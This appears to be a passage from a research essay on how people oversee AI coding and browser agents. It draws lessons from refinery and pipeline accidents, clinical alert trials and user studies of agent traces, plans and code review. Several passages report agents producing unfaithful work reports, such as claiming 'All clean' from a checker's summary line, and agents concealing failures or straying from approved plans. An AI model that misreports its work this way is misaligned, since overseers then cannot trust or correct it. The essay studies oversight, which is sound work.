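The details suggest why. Clinicians accepted 40% of the alerts when the patient had taken such a painkiller before, and 96% (912 of 949) when the patient had not. A clinician who sees that a patient has already taken the drug may reasonably think the alert adds little. Without that history, the clinician probably learns something new about the patient from the alert and has an obvious response, which is to prescribe something else. Acceptance also varied from 96% in emergency care to 43% in rheumatology,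 where patients may well have fewer good alternatives. Accepting an alert doesn't prove that the patient benefited, but these numbers are hard to reconcile with the idea that doctors dismiss every alert.

Plans are a similar exception in Claude Code. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, 13 times the rate for permission prompts. A plan appears before the work starts, when users are still thinking about what they want, and it concerns choices they have opinions about. Many users may have preferred another approach or thought of something new, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they caught faults. But they must usually have read at least part of the plan to know they wanted something else.

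A prompt about an agent's action could borrow some of these features. "Run this script?" gives a developer almost nothing to judge. A warning that the script will delete 340 rows from the live billing table, and that no backup exists, gives her facts she may not have and a real choice. The designer needs software that can work out what a script will do, and a wrong description would be worse than none.

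The prompt also has to be rare. With the invented figures above, a detector that checked only the ten irreversible actions would interrupt the developer about once every four hours of agent work, and three in five alerts would be correct. It would flag 72% of all harmful actions. For actions that can still be reversed, Yan suggests a short countdown, after which the agent goes ahead unless the user cancels, so the work doesn't wait for a response.

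A countdown helps only if somebody is watching, and a developer who has moved on to another task probably isn't. Neither a countdown nor a rare, well-worded prompt would have revealed the missing refunds, which were visible only in the code and its results.

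## Does a better display help people find faults?

A better display can make a fault easier to notice and understand, but it can't help people who never open it, and it can't make anyone act. Engineers learned how much layout matters from accidents in which operators had the numbers they needed, but on separate screens.

### Flow in and flow out

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's Texas City refinery were restarting a unit with a tall distillation tower, and more liquid was going into the tower than coming out. At 1:04 p.m. the level indicator showed 7.9 feet of liquid and a slowly falling level, but the real level was 158 feet and rising. About 16 minutes later, explosions killed 15 people.

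According to the US Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), the control room operator could see the flow into the unit on one screen and the flow out of it on another, but the software didn't calculate the difference. To spot the imbalance, he would have had to open one screen, remember the number, open the other and subtract.

He had little reason to try. He expected the level to fall as the tower warmed up, and the indicator showed it falling. A separate high-level alarm should have sounded, but it had failed. The operators didn't know at what level it was meant to sound, so its silence seemed to confirm the reading. Nobody could check the level by eye because the sight glass was too dirty to read.

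The fault was the difference between two flows. The screens displayed each flow but did not directly display the difference. A developer has the same problem when the instruction to subtract refunds is at the top of a long session and the code that ignores them is in a diff at the bottom.

A better screen might not have been enough, because the operator was also overloaded and probably tired. He was running three units, which BP estimated took about 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift in normal conditions. He had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row. His supervisor had left for a family emergency, and nobody with experience of the unit had taken over.

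But the display problem was an old one. At Milford Haven, the Welsh refinery with the alarm flood, the screens showed the plant in separate sections with no overview, and the operators didn't know how to calculate the balance themselves. In 1997 HSE recommended overview screens, with balance summaries where appropriate.

### Watching pipelines from a distance

Pipeline operators, called controllers, use SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) software to monitor and control equipment remotely. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Supervisory Control and Data Acquisition (SCADA) in Liquid Pipelines* (2005) examined 13 pipeline accidents and found that some aspect of the SCADA system had made ten of them worse. The main problem was delay in responding to leaks, which the study attributes to training and decisions as well as alarms and screens.

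The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2005), a letter to the pipeline regulator about the same study, describes cluttered screens with poor contrast, too many colours, and colours that colour-blind controllers couldn't tell apart. One control room labelled its alarms with codes that were more useful for fixing the software than for understanding the pipeline.

Another company showed the volumes entering and leaving a stretch of pipe on a single display, a change Texas City also needed. This helped the company's controllers identify leaks quickly, but the NTSB does not report how many leaks they caught or how many they would have caught with separate screens.

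The letter also describes a kind of accidental experiment during a 1996 pipeline leak near Gramercy, Louisiana. An alarm indicated that more liquid was entering the pipeline than leaving it. It appeared 11 seconds after one alarm and 4 seconds before another, and the controller misinterpreted it without reading all the text. An hour later, the same type of alarm appeared by itself, and he understood it and responded. The extra hour may have given him other clues, but the other alarms around the first one probably contributed to his mistake.

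### Redesigning the screen

A designer can start with an overview that shows the whole process, from what enters to what leaves. Controllers open the detailed screens only when they need to investigate something. At Texas City, an overview would have shown the flow in and the flow out side by side.

The designer can then remove most of the colour. Engineers call the result a high-performance display. Pipeline & Gas Journal's *Five Practical Elements Of Effective SCADA Graphics* (2013) recommends a light grey background, with greys and muted colours for routine information. Red is for urgent alarms, yellow for high-priority alarms and cyan for low-priority ones. If running pumps are bright green and full tanks are bright red, a new red alarm stands out less. In the SEEV model's terms, the aim is to make salience match value. A label or shape should also show what the colour means, for controllers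 who can't tell the colours apart.

The designer next adds a small trend graph of the past few hours beside the number, with the normal range marked, because a reading of 78% doesn't show whether a tank is filling or emptying. But training coordinators told the NTSB that trend screens were among the things controllers found hardest to understand. And at Texas City, a graph of the level would have shown a reassuring fall because the instrument was wrong.

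To expose a bad instrument, the display has to show how the readings depend on each other. Displays that draw these physical relations are called ecological interfaces. For liquid in a tower, the relation is

change in contents = amount in − amount out.

Suppose 100 gallons a minute flow into a tank and 20 flow out. The contents must then grow by 80 gallons a minute. If the display draws the two flows as bars beside the level, the operator can see a long bar for the inflow and a short one for the outflow, but a falling level. These readings can't all be right, so he knows he should find out which is wrong before pumping in more liquid.

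A display like this would make the missing refunds just as visible. The amount owed should equal approved charges minus refunds. If the agent's summary listed a test member with 50 approved, 50 refunded and 50 owed, most developers would see the problem at once, without reading any code. However, somebody has to state that relation first, and many coding tasks don't have one this simple.

### The leak that the software detected

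NTSB's *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012) reconstructs how controllers in the company's control room in Edmonton, Canada, missed a leak at Marshall, Michigan, for more than 17 hours, even though the software did calculate the balance.

The pipe broke on the evening of 25 July 2010, in the last minute of a planned shutdown. Within about five minutes, the software compared the oil going in with the oil coming out and raised the alarm for its largest category of leak. An analyst blamed column separation, a bubble of vapour in a pipe that isn't completely full, which can trigger the same alarm. The alarm soon cleared by itself because the oil had stopped flowing, and the operator on the next shift didn't hear about the alarm.

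Early the next morning, that operator restarted the line, and the leak alarms returned. Company rules required him to stop if he couldn't clear a column separation within ten minutes. A colleague pointed to a draft procedure that allowed longer, and the shift lead estimated that filling the gap would take about 20 minutes.

After nearly an hour, oil was going in at about 396,000 gallons an hour, but only 71,062 gallons had reached the far end since the restart, about 11 minutes' worth at that rate. The operator told a colleague that either the line had drained during the shutdown "or else I'm leaking". The shift lead then had him shut the line down.

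The analyst told a supervisor that the alarm was false because the software was unreliable during column separation. They then tried a second restart. An operator at the receiving terminal later said he had warned them about a leak and that the analyst had dismissed his concerns. The two restarts accounted for 81% of the 843,444 gallons spilled. A manager had approved a third restart before a gas company worker phoned to report oil in a creek.

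The controllers noticed the imbalance and discussed it at length but settled on the wrong explanation. The display contributed to the mistake, because its alarm could mean either a leak or a bubble and disappeared when the pumps stopped. The procedure also had a way around the ten-minute limit, and the team gave more weight to the analyst's explanation than to the doubts of the people moving the oil.

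Their explanation was at least plausible, since the line had had three column separations in the previous 12 months (Inside Climate News, *Enbridge Restarted Ruptured Oil Pipeline —Twice*). But the company had made the same mistake in 1991. The Tyee (2012) quotes the NTSB's finding that the ten-minute rule dated from a rupture in Minnesota that year, when controllers also blamed column separation and pumped oil into a broken pipe for more than an hour.

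A better display could have shown the volume of missing oil beside the volume that a bubble might occupy. Once the first exceeded the second, a bubble alone could no longer explain the loss. But the shift lead had already done roughly this calculation by hand. The pumping went well past his estimate, and the team still restarted the line. By then, a rule that nobody in the room could waive would probably have helped more than another graph.

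### What people miss in an agent's trace

Accident investigators start from failures, so they can show how a layout hid a fault but not how many faults a better layout would reveal. To measure that, researchers have to test people on known faults using different displays. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues did this with the browser agent Magentic-UI in three studies of 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents.

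The researchers first watched people use the existing display. Participants ran three tasks at once, to encourage multitasking: having the agent put a pizza in a cart, collect recipes for tuna appetisers, and work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Of 31 completed attempts, 16 ended with a wrong result, including ten of the 12 aquarium attempts.

In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer. Only two people noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State. The agent had prompted one of them about it, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment.

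Participants found the trace wordy and repetitive, and many concentrated on the final answer. They didn't always investigate the problems they noticed. One person saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway.

### Three shorter versions

The researchers then designed three summaries and tested them on 12 people, eight of whom had taken part in the first study. The flowchart showed the agent's main steps as boxes joined by arrows. The citation design explained the answer in a short text, with underlined phrases that opened the matching screenshots. The specification design listed the requirements and assumptions described earlier. The full trace was always available.

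With each design, each person judged three finished answers, two of which were wrong. The counts below are calculated from the study's percentages. On some tasks, "insufficient information" also counted as a correct judgement.

| | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 (92%) | 391 s |
| Citation | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 (83%) | 390 s |
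| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 (100%) | 525 s |

People who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake, because an agent can visit sensible websites in a sensible order and still copy the wrong number from one of them. The specification drew attention to the requirements the answer had to meet. It also showed what the agent hadn't been able to find. One participant said the other two designs hid these gaps behind false confidence.

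The specification's lead is less certain than it looks in the table. Each design had its own set of tasks, so some of the difference may come from easier questions. People also spent longer with the specification and went back to the full trace more often (eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citation design). Some of them found the specification's lists confusing without an account of what the agent had done, so they may have caught more errors partly because the specification led them to check the trace.

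### Faster, surer and no better at catching errors

In the last study, the researchers built the specification into the full trace, adding the symbols and links described earlier. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with a version of the old one. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants had about five minutes per answer.

| | Old interface | New interface | Hedges' g |
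|---|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) | 0.18 |
| Time taken when they caught an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 |
| Confidence when they missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 |

Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the data, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The new interface therefore barely changed people's accuracy, but it made them moderately faster when they caught an error and much more confident when they missed one.

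Based on the published averages, people seem to have caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. Accuracy rose from 73% to 77% only because people rejected two fewer right answers with the new one. That makes the rise much less encouraging for an overseer whose job is to catch faults.

The added confidence is a problem because someone who feels sure of a wrong answer is less likely to look again. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks raised people's confidence. They had based the ticks on the agent's own account, even where that account was wrong. People also tended to check what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere.

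The study may understate how much the design can help. Participants could use the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which would have helped them equally with either interface. Few people would do that in everyday work, so the display might matter more there, but the ticks might also mislead people more.

### What 12 people can show

Twelve people are enough to reveal common problems. If a quarter of users would misread a display, there is about a 97% chance (1 − 0.75¹²) that at least one person in a sample of 12 will misread it. The first study was therefore a good way to learn what goes wrong with a long trace.

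Comparing hit rates takes far more people. Even if we treat the judgements as independent, 24 wrong answers per interface can't rule out a true difference of nearly 30 percentage points in either direction. A study would need about 375 wrong answers per interface to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 54% to 64%. With two for each person, that means nearly 190 people.

The other two results are also uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the time saved includes zero, so the new interface may not have made people faster. The interval for confidence in missed errors runs from 0.01 to 1.88, which is from almost no effect to a very large one. Both intervals are rough because they treat repeated judgements by the same people as if they came from different people. The study gives a good reason to measure confidence when testing a new display, but it doesn't show how large the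 problem is.

### A diagram that did work

*From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reports a much better result for a diagram. The diagram comes from VibeTrace, a system built on the coding agent OpenCode. VibeTrace divides a run into one card per subtask and draws the agent's actions on each card as connected icons. Icons are larger for actions that took longer and red for actions that failed. Clicking an icon opens the matching part of the conversation.

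Twenty people answered multiple-choice questions about ten traces from real coding sessions, with one question per trace, such as where an error was or what had caused it. Each person answered five questions using VibeTrace and five using OpenCode's ordinary text log. They got 95% right with VibeTrace and 76% with the log, and took 44 seconds per question with VibeTrace and 100 with the log. Both differences were statistically significant.

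This diagram did so well and the flowchart for Magentic-UI did worst partly because the comparisons differed. VibeTrace was compared only with a plain log, while the flowchart was compared with two other summaries. The tasks also differed. VibeTrace's users answered questions about what had happened during a run, and the display marked the failed steps in red. Magentic-UI's users had to judge whether a final answer was right, often when every step appeared to have succeeded.

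If that explains the gap, a diagram helps people find out why an agent got stuck but is poorly suited to discovering that it did the wrong thing without any visible failure. The function that ignored refunds passed its automatic checks, so VibeTrace would have had no failed test to mark in red.

Even a red mark may not need attention. In one case Yan and colleagues describe, a user asked an agent to compare two interface techniques and present the results as a web page. The diagram showed three errors. One was a temporary limit on web searches, which did no lasting harm. The other two led him to the real problem, a missing tool that the agent needed to save files. If agents often recover from failed commands, a display that marks every failure in red will use its strongest colour for routine events, as some pipeline screens did.

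VibeTrace also gives people a better reason to look for faults, because a user who finds a bad decision can go back to the step before it and start a new branch, keeping the work up to that point. One user did this when an agent chose a visual style without asking him. Finding the step where a task went wrong is much less useful to developers who have to restart the whole task after a correction.

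### Previews in a shopping chat

When an agent works in a web shop, its user has to follow both the chat and the changing page. *When Interfaces “Act for You”* (2026) used eye tracking to study how 72 people divided their attention between the two. In some tasks the agent only recommended products, and in others it filled the cart and chose the delivery. Half the participants saw brief statements of what the agent was doing. The others also got a preview of each action and a short reason for it.

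The previews increased the chat's share of people's gaze by about five percentage points. When the agent acted for them, people who saw previews also looked at the updated cart or controls about a third of a second sooner. But they were about as likely as people who didn't see previews to change or undo what the agent had done.

The experiment didn't test agent failures, so it doesn't show that previews fail to help people catch mistakes. Someone who changed the delivery option may have just preferred another one. People reported trusting the agent more when they saw previews, but the study's ratings call for caution because it reports an average transparency rating of 5.18 on a scale that ends at 5.

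A researcher could test whether previews help by planting errors, even without a working agent. In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (Liang, Barik and colleagues, 2026), a researcher secretly played the part of an agent that 20 people used to book holiday rentals or shop online, and some of the tasks included errors. A researcher could use the same method in the shopping study by putting the wrong size or a second pair of shoes in the cart, then counting how many people correct it with and without a preview.

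## Does it help to put the evidence inside existing work?

Designers who put information into an order form or a diff assume people will have to open that form or diff anyway. Most of the evidence on whether this works comes from medicine, where researchers have run trials of clinical decision support since the 1970s. This software advises a clinician about a particular patient, for example by reminding them that a test is overdue.

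### Advice that comes to the clinician

*Improving clinical practice using clinical decision support systems* (Kawamoto, Houlihan and Balas, 2005) reviewed 70 studies and found that decision support improved practice in 68% of the trials. Of the systems that gave clinicians advice automatically, 75% succeeded, compared with none of those that required clinicians to seek it out. The Massachusetts antibiotic dashboard, which most clinicians never opened, fits that pattern.

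A later, larger review seems to point the other way. In *Features of effective computerised clinical decision support systems*, Roshanov, Fernandes and colleagues (2013) analysed 162 trials and counted a system as effective if it significantly improved its main measures of care or of patients' health. Of the 162 systems, 94 (58%) were effective. But systems that showed their advice inside electronic charting or ordering screens succeeded less often (odds ratio 0.37). If a system outside those screens had a 70% chance of success, an otherwise similar one inside them would have about a 46% chance.

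Both findings can be true, because advice can arrive automatically without appearing in the charting software. In early trials at Wishard Memorial Hospital in Indianapolis, a computer checked the records of the next day's patients each evening and printed reminders, which staff attached to the front of the charts. The doctors didn't have to fetch this advice, and it didn't compete with other alerts on a screen.

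However, the reviews contradict each other on two points. Kawamoto and colleagues found that systems built into charting or ordering software had a success rate 37 percentage points higher than stand-alone ones. Roshanov and colleagues found no significant link between automatic delivery and success.

Timing may explain part of this. Kawamoto's search ended in 2003 and Roshanov's in January 2010, and Roshanov and colleagues suggest that clinicians began to ignore prompts as institutions added more of them to the same screens. Statistics may explain some of the rest. Kawamoto and colleagues tested 15 features on trials with only 23 failures, which makes chance findings likely. Their result for built-in systems also came from a simple comparison, and being built in wasn't one of the four features that predicted success when they analysed the features together. Roshanov and colleagues limited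 their main analysis to six features, but they warn that it is still observational. Institutions that put advice into charting software may differ from others in ways nobody recorded.

Trials that compare two versions of a system avoid much of this problem. *A systematic review of trials evaluating success factors of interventions* (Van de Velde, Heselmans and colleagues, 2018) found 66 such trials. In the three that compared automatic advice with advice on demand, clinicians followed recommended practice more often when the advice was automatic, by a median of 22.2 percentage points. The reviewers have low certainty in that figure, but it agrees with Kawamoto's result and with what happened to the dashboard.

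So there is a fairly good case for sparing people a search, but whether to put the evidence on the busiest screen depends on what else is there. Hospitals have had trouble keeping those screens clear. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* found that administrators called an alert successful if it worked as designed and helped the hospital comply with regulations or respond to a safety event. Clinicians judged it by whether it changed how they treated the patient. An alert that meets the administrators' standard can therefore stay in place for years without helping anyone.

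A diff could fill up with comments in the same way. If a test runner, a security scanner, a style checker and a second AI model all comment on it, a developer may scroll past the comment about refunds.

### How much the advice changes

*Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care* (Kwan, Lo and colleagues, 2020) estimated the benefit of these systems from 122 trials with about 1.2 million patients. Every system was part of a health record that clinicians already used, so the review can't show whether advice works better inside the record than outside it. On average, the advice raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by 5.8 percentage points, which would take the typical control group from 39.4% to about 45%.

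The effect on health was smaller still. In the 30 trials that reported results such as blood pressure control, the median gain was 0.3 percentage points.

But results varied widely around the average. A quarter of the trials reported gains in recommended care of 10 points or more, and one reported a gain of 62. Kwan and colleagues found larger gains in children's care and in places where few patients had been getting the recommended care, but these two factors explained almost none of the variation. They describe achieving a worthwhile improvement as largely trial and error.

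*A multi-site randomized trial of a clinical decision support intervention* reports one of the larger effects. The software looked for diagnoses missing from a patient's problem list, the summary of conditions in the record. Clinicians who saw an alert added the missing diagnosis 22.1% of the time, compared with 2.3% in the control group, where the software logged the alert but didn't show it. Even with the alert, clinicians left most of the missing diagnoses off the list. They added 32.6% of missing high blood fat diagnoses but only 9.3% of missing heart attack diagnoses.

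### A pop-up and a line in the panel

*Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) compared two places to put advice in a health record, in a randomised trial at neurology clinics in Tennessee. A statistical model estimated each patient's chance of attempting suicide within 30 days. If the estimate was 2% or higher, the record displayed advice for the clinician to assess the risk in person.

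In about half of these encounters, the advice popped up on the screen. In the others, the patient summary panel showed the words "elevated suicide risk score", and the clinician could hover over them to see the same advice.

| | Pop-up | Panel only |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 289 | 307 |
| Clinician chose to screen the patient | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) |
| Notes contain a risk assessment after that choice | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) |

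A year earlier, without any such advice, clinicians had documented an assessment in 8% of comparable encounters, so the line in the panel seems to have had no effect. The line was inside their existing work in that the panel was part of every patient's record, but they could finish the visit without using it, and nearly all of them did.

The pop-up did much better, though by less than the first row suggests. In 58 of the 121 encounters where clinicians chose to screen, their notes contained no assessment. Some may have asked the patient without writing it down, and others may have picked whichever answer closed the window.

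The trial can't show whether the extra screening protected anyone. The model's estimates implied about 19 suicide attempts among the 561 patients in the following month, but the records show none in either group. Some attempts may have gone unrecorded, and the model may also have flagged patients far too often.

Even an alert that people have to answer can reach the wrong person. *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing* describes a London hospital where a prompt to assess the risk of blood clots appeared when someone opened the medication page. On ward rounds, senior doctors generally decided what to prescribe, and junior doctors or nurses entered it, so the prompt often went to someone who hadn't made the decision. An agent's warning could also reach the wrong person if a product manager approves the plan and a junior developer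 merges the code.

Kwan and colleagues also point out that a doctor who orders a powerful antibiotic may be worried that a very sick patient will get worse, and a pop-up about the drug's approved uses doesn't address that worry.

### Asking for a reason

A designer can also make the evidence harder to ignore by requiring anyone who overrides the advice to give a reason. The findings of all three broad reviews support this. In Kawamoto's review, systems that asked for a reason were 41 percentage points more likely to succeed. In Roshanov's, the odds ratio was 11.23, but that estimate is very imprecise, with a confidence interval from about 2 to 64. In Kwan's, asking for a reason was associated with an extra 4.8 points of improvement, but the confidence interval starts at 0.1.

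The direct comparisons are much less encouraging. Van de Velde and colleagues found one trial that required clinicians to respond to the advice and adjusted for baseline differences between the groups. The requirement improved practice by 0.1 points. In three other trials, the median effect was slightly negative. The certainty is again low, and a required response can be just a click, which demands less than a written reason. Still, requiring a response looks better when researchers compare different systems than when they compare similar systems with and without the requirement.

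Stronger demands do change behaviour. Roshanov and colleagues describe a trial of an alert about combining warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with an antibiotic that interacts with it. To go ahead, prescribers had to enter a particular diagnosis and confirm it, or contact the pharmacist. They dropped the order 57% of the time, compared with 13% when a pharmacist called to advise against it. But the researchers stopped the trial early because the alert had delayed treatment that four patients needed.

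*Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians* cites an even blunter method. Doctors who tried to repeat any of more than 1,200 laboratory tests got an alert and had to phone the laboratory to proceed. They phoned after only 3% of the alerts. The scheme saved about $184,000 over two years, not counting the doctors' time. The 3% figure doesn't show how many of the abandoned tests patients needed, since a busy doctor might skip a useful test to avoid a phone call.

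A software team could require developers to write a sentence whenever they merge a change despite a reviewer's warning, which would at least give an investigator something to read. But if the warnings came several times a day and were mostly wrong, developers would soon just write "not relevant".

### Reviewing code with an AI label

Many software teams already require someone to look at a code change before it is merged. A developer proposes the change in a pull request, a colleague reads the diff and comments on it, and the team merges the change or sends it back.

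In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) asked 32 practitioners from 20 organisations to review four Python files while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. The files averaged 77 lines, and participants had up to ten minutes for each. Human developers wrote the original code before ChatGPT or GitHub Copilot came out, but the researchers labelled parts of it as the output of a fictional AI tool. Each part carried the label for only some participants, so differences in the code can't explain the results.

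People looked longer at code with the label, though the difference was negligible for short, simple passages. They spent about 5 seconds more than the usual 15 on a six-line passage with nested conditions, and about 15 seconds (60%) more on a 25-line passage.

The researchers also measured the length of the eye's jumps, because short jumps suggest line-by-line reading and long ones suggest skimming. The label made no detectable difference to jump length, although many participants said they had reviewed the AI code more thoroughly. But jump length is a rough guide to thoroughness, because reading the same lines twice takes longer and may be useful, yet doesn't change the length of the jumps.

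The files contained planted faults, but Khojah and colleagues didn't score who found them. They cite an eye-tracking study by Chandrika and colleagues in which people who looked longer at faulty code also found more bugs. Looking longer may help people find bugs, or people may keep looking at a bug once they have spotted it.

Twenty of the 32 participants said the label didn't change their approach, although some still gave the labelled code "a glance to see if it is doing something absolutely stupid". The other 12 changed their criteria according to how much they trusted AI. Those who trusted it more expected sound logic and looked for problems of style and consistency, while those who trusted it less checked the logic. A reviewer who assumed the logic was sound would be unlikely to find the missing refunds.

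They might also have relied on tests if they had been given any. Khojah and colleagues report that in earlier work by Bertram and colleagues, reviewers shifted their gaze from the code to the tests when they believed a machine had written the patch. But tests can miss faults, as they did with the refunds fault.

The label in this study was a highlighted box that also contained a date and the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, so some of the extra attention may have come from the highlighting or the added text. Fourteen participants found the prompt useful, and seven of them treated it as a requirement to check the code against. One engineer with ten years' experience looked back and forth between the prompt and the function.

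This is the most direct example of evidence placed inside existing work. If "subtract refunds from the balance" appears just above the function, a reviewer doesn't have to remember it from the start of a long session. The study doesn't show whether the comparison helped anyone find a fault. If the prompt never mentioned refunds, the comparison would give false reassurance.

Order could matter too, because most participants worked from the top of a file to the bottom. Khojah and colleagues varied the order of the four files and found no clear effect on how long people looked, but participants had a separate ten minutes for each file. In a real pull request, reviewers divide their time among the files and may have little left for the last one. A review tool could list the files that handle money or delete data first, regardless of their names.

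### What happens to real pull requests

Outside the laboratory, AI code may get less discussion than human code. *Let the Agent Do It?* cites a study by Gao and colleagues, who found that teams merged pull requests co-written with AI faster, and with fewer comments and reviews, than purely human ones.

This doesn't necessarily mean reviewers were careless. The AI changes may have been simpler, or the developers may have corrected them before opening the pull request. A reviewer may also read everything and find nothing to comment on. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to compare changes of similar size and difficulty and count the faults that were found later.

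Volume is another possible reason. *Let the Agent Do It?* also cites a field study at Microsoft by Murphy-Hill and colleagues, which found that developers who adopted coding agents kept merging more pull requests than before. Khojah's participants had up to ten minutes for 77 lines. At that pace, a 1,000-line change would take more than two hours to review, and few teams set aside that much time for each change.

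### Checking partway through a task

An early mistake may spoil all of the agent's later work before a reviewer sees the pull request. A checkpoint during the task can catch it sooner. *Let the Agent Do It?* also describes work by Zhou and colleagues, who treated where to place these checkpoints as a scheduling problem. Their 48 participants preferred confirming at intermediate points to confirming only at the end.

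That is a preference, and people can prefer a design that doesn't help them catch more errors. But there is a sound reason to like intermediate checks, as a simple invented example can show.

Suppose a task has 60 steps of one minute each. Each step has a 1% chance of a mistake that makes all later work useless. A check takes two minutes and always finds any mistake, and the agent then redoes the work from that point without making another.

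| When the overseer checks | Time checking | Average time redoing work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only at the end | 2 min | 15.2 min | 17.2 min |
| After steps 20, 40 and 60 | 6 min | 5.9 min | 11.9 min |
| After every step | 120 min | 0.6 min | 120.6 min |

Three checks are the best choice here. More generally, if c is the time a check takes, r the time to redo a step and p the chance of a mistake at each step, the best number of steps between checks is roughly

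√(2c ÷ (p × r)).

With these numbers that is √(4 ÷ 0.01), or 20. If the agent becomes four times as reliable, the best gap doubles to 40.

This calculation counts a minute of the overseer's time the same as a minute of the agent's, which few employers would accept. If her time is worth five times as much, each check counts as ten minutes, and a single check at the end gives the lowest total for this task. Confirmation at the end therefore makes sense for a short task that the agent can easily redo.

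Real steps aren't equally risky, so evenly spaced checks are seldom ideal. A good time for a check is after the agent has interpreted an unclear instruction and before it builds on that interpretation. In the aquarium task, for example, the agent could have asked where the family lived before comparing prices. An irreversible action needs a check beforehand regardless of the formula's result, because the formula counts only wasted time. The example also assumes that the overseer does every check well, but Anthropic's testers were less likely to stop a dangerous command after many prompts than early in a session.

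*Let the Agent Do It?* describes Hedwig, a system by Shukla and colleagues that learns from developers' past decisions and feedback when a coding agent should ask for their input. The paper advises against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may reflect fatigue.

### An approved plan can still go wrong

The plan is the earliest checkpoint, and people seem to take it seriously, since Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see. However, the agent may not follow the plan, and developers who treat the plan as proof of what the agent did would miss this.

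Mitchell and colleagues give several reasons why reviewing an agent's plan isn't enough. Many agents use one model to plan, another to carry out the steps and a third to evaluate them, and important information can get lost between models. An agent may call the right tool with the wrong settings or misrepresent what the tool returned. Its final report may conceal a failure. Mitchell and colleagues don't estimate how often agents depart from approved plans, so we can't tell from their argument how much plan review misses.

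Some departures from the plan are also improvements. If the plan names the wrong file and the agent finds the billing code somewhere else, the agent should depart from the plan. An alert for every departure would therefore produce many false alarms. A short list at the top of the diff would probably work better, showing departures such as files the plan didn't mention or a database command it didn't include. Software could compile the list from the action log, without relying on the agent's account of what it did.

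But an agent can follow the plan and still leave out the refunds, in which case a list of departures from the plan would be empty. If a third of serious faults start in the plan, even a perfect review of the plan would stop only that third, and somebody would have to find the rest in the code or its results.

Stating the expected result in the plan can make that later search easier. A developer already editing the plan could add, in one line, that a member with a full refund owes nothing. The review tool could then run the finished function on that case and show the result beside the changed lines.

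## Why do people look at a fault and still miss it?

A developer can run an example that exposes missing refunds, see a balance of 50 instead of zero, and still accept the code. Dissanayake and colleagues recorded five cases like this, where people produced evidence of a planted fault but didn't recognise it.

Sometimes people don't know what a sign of a fault means. Sometimes they do, but the work looks finished, so they never test the part that is wrong. And sometimes the display itself is wrong, so even a careful reader is misled. These problems need different remedies. Training someone to read a display, for example, doesn't help if the display is wrong.

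### A label that nine pilots looked at

A 2007 study by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens, described by Mumaw and Billman, provides the clearest evidence that people can read a sign without understanding it. Twenty experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots each flew for an hour in a full simulator while the researchers tracked their eyes and set up awkward events in the automation.

One event involved vertical navigation (VNAV), the automation that manages the aircraft's climb, cruise and descent. In the mode labelled VNAV PTH, the aircraft follows its programmed path and starts down at the planned point, but in VNAV ALT it holds its altitude and flies past that point. The researchers put the aircraft into VNAV ALT during the cruise, so a pilot who wanted to descend on time had to notice the label, know what it meant and change the mode.

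Four of the 20 pilots made sure they were in VNAV PTH in time. Of the other 16, nine looked at the VNAV ALT label and did nothing. The four successful pilots presumably looked at the label too, so scoring by gaze instead of action would raise the number of successes from four to 13.

Many of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised and couldn't explain why it happened. They may have read the VNAV mode without registering it, or registered it without knowing what the aircraft would do. The researchers also asked them how each mode behaves, and found that the failures came partly from gaps in the pilots' knowledge and partly from automation that gave little sign of what it was doing.

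The pilots watched basic flight values far more than the mode labels. They often didn't verify a mode they had selected themselves, or notice when the system changed mode on its own. This is understandable because a wrong mode during cruise can leave the speed and altitude exactly right, so nothing looks wrong until the aircraft should descend. A label that stated the consequence, such as "will not descend", would take less knowledge to understand than a three-letter abbreviation.

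Software tools produce signs that are just as easy to misread. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that ran Biome, a program that checks code for errors and untidy formatting. The agent kept only the summary line, "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied.", and reported "All clean". That line shows only that the check ran, and Biome can print it alongside a list of errors. A later check did find a formatting error. A developer who saw the line and didn't know Biome well would probably have made the same mistake.

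People can know what a sign means and still miss it, because they tend to see what they expect. Mumaw and Billman cite an experiment by Simons and Chabris in which viewers were asked to follow one part of the action in a video. Almost half failed to notice something unexpected in the same place, such as a "gorilla" walking through. In several air crashes, a pilot who was probably disoriented kept pushing the nose down while a "terrain, terrain" alarm sounded, in some cases for as long as ten seconds. These are extreme cases, but a developer reading a diff can also be so sure of one explanation that she misses the evidence against it.

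### Six functions that looked finished

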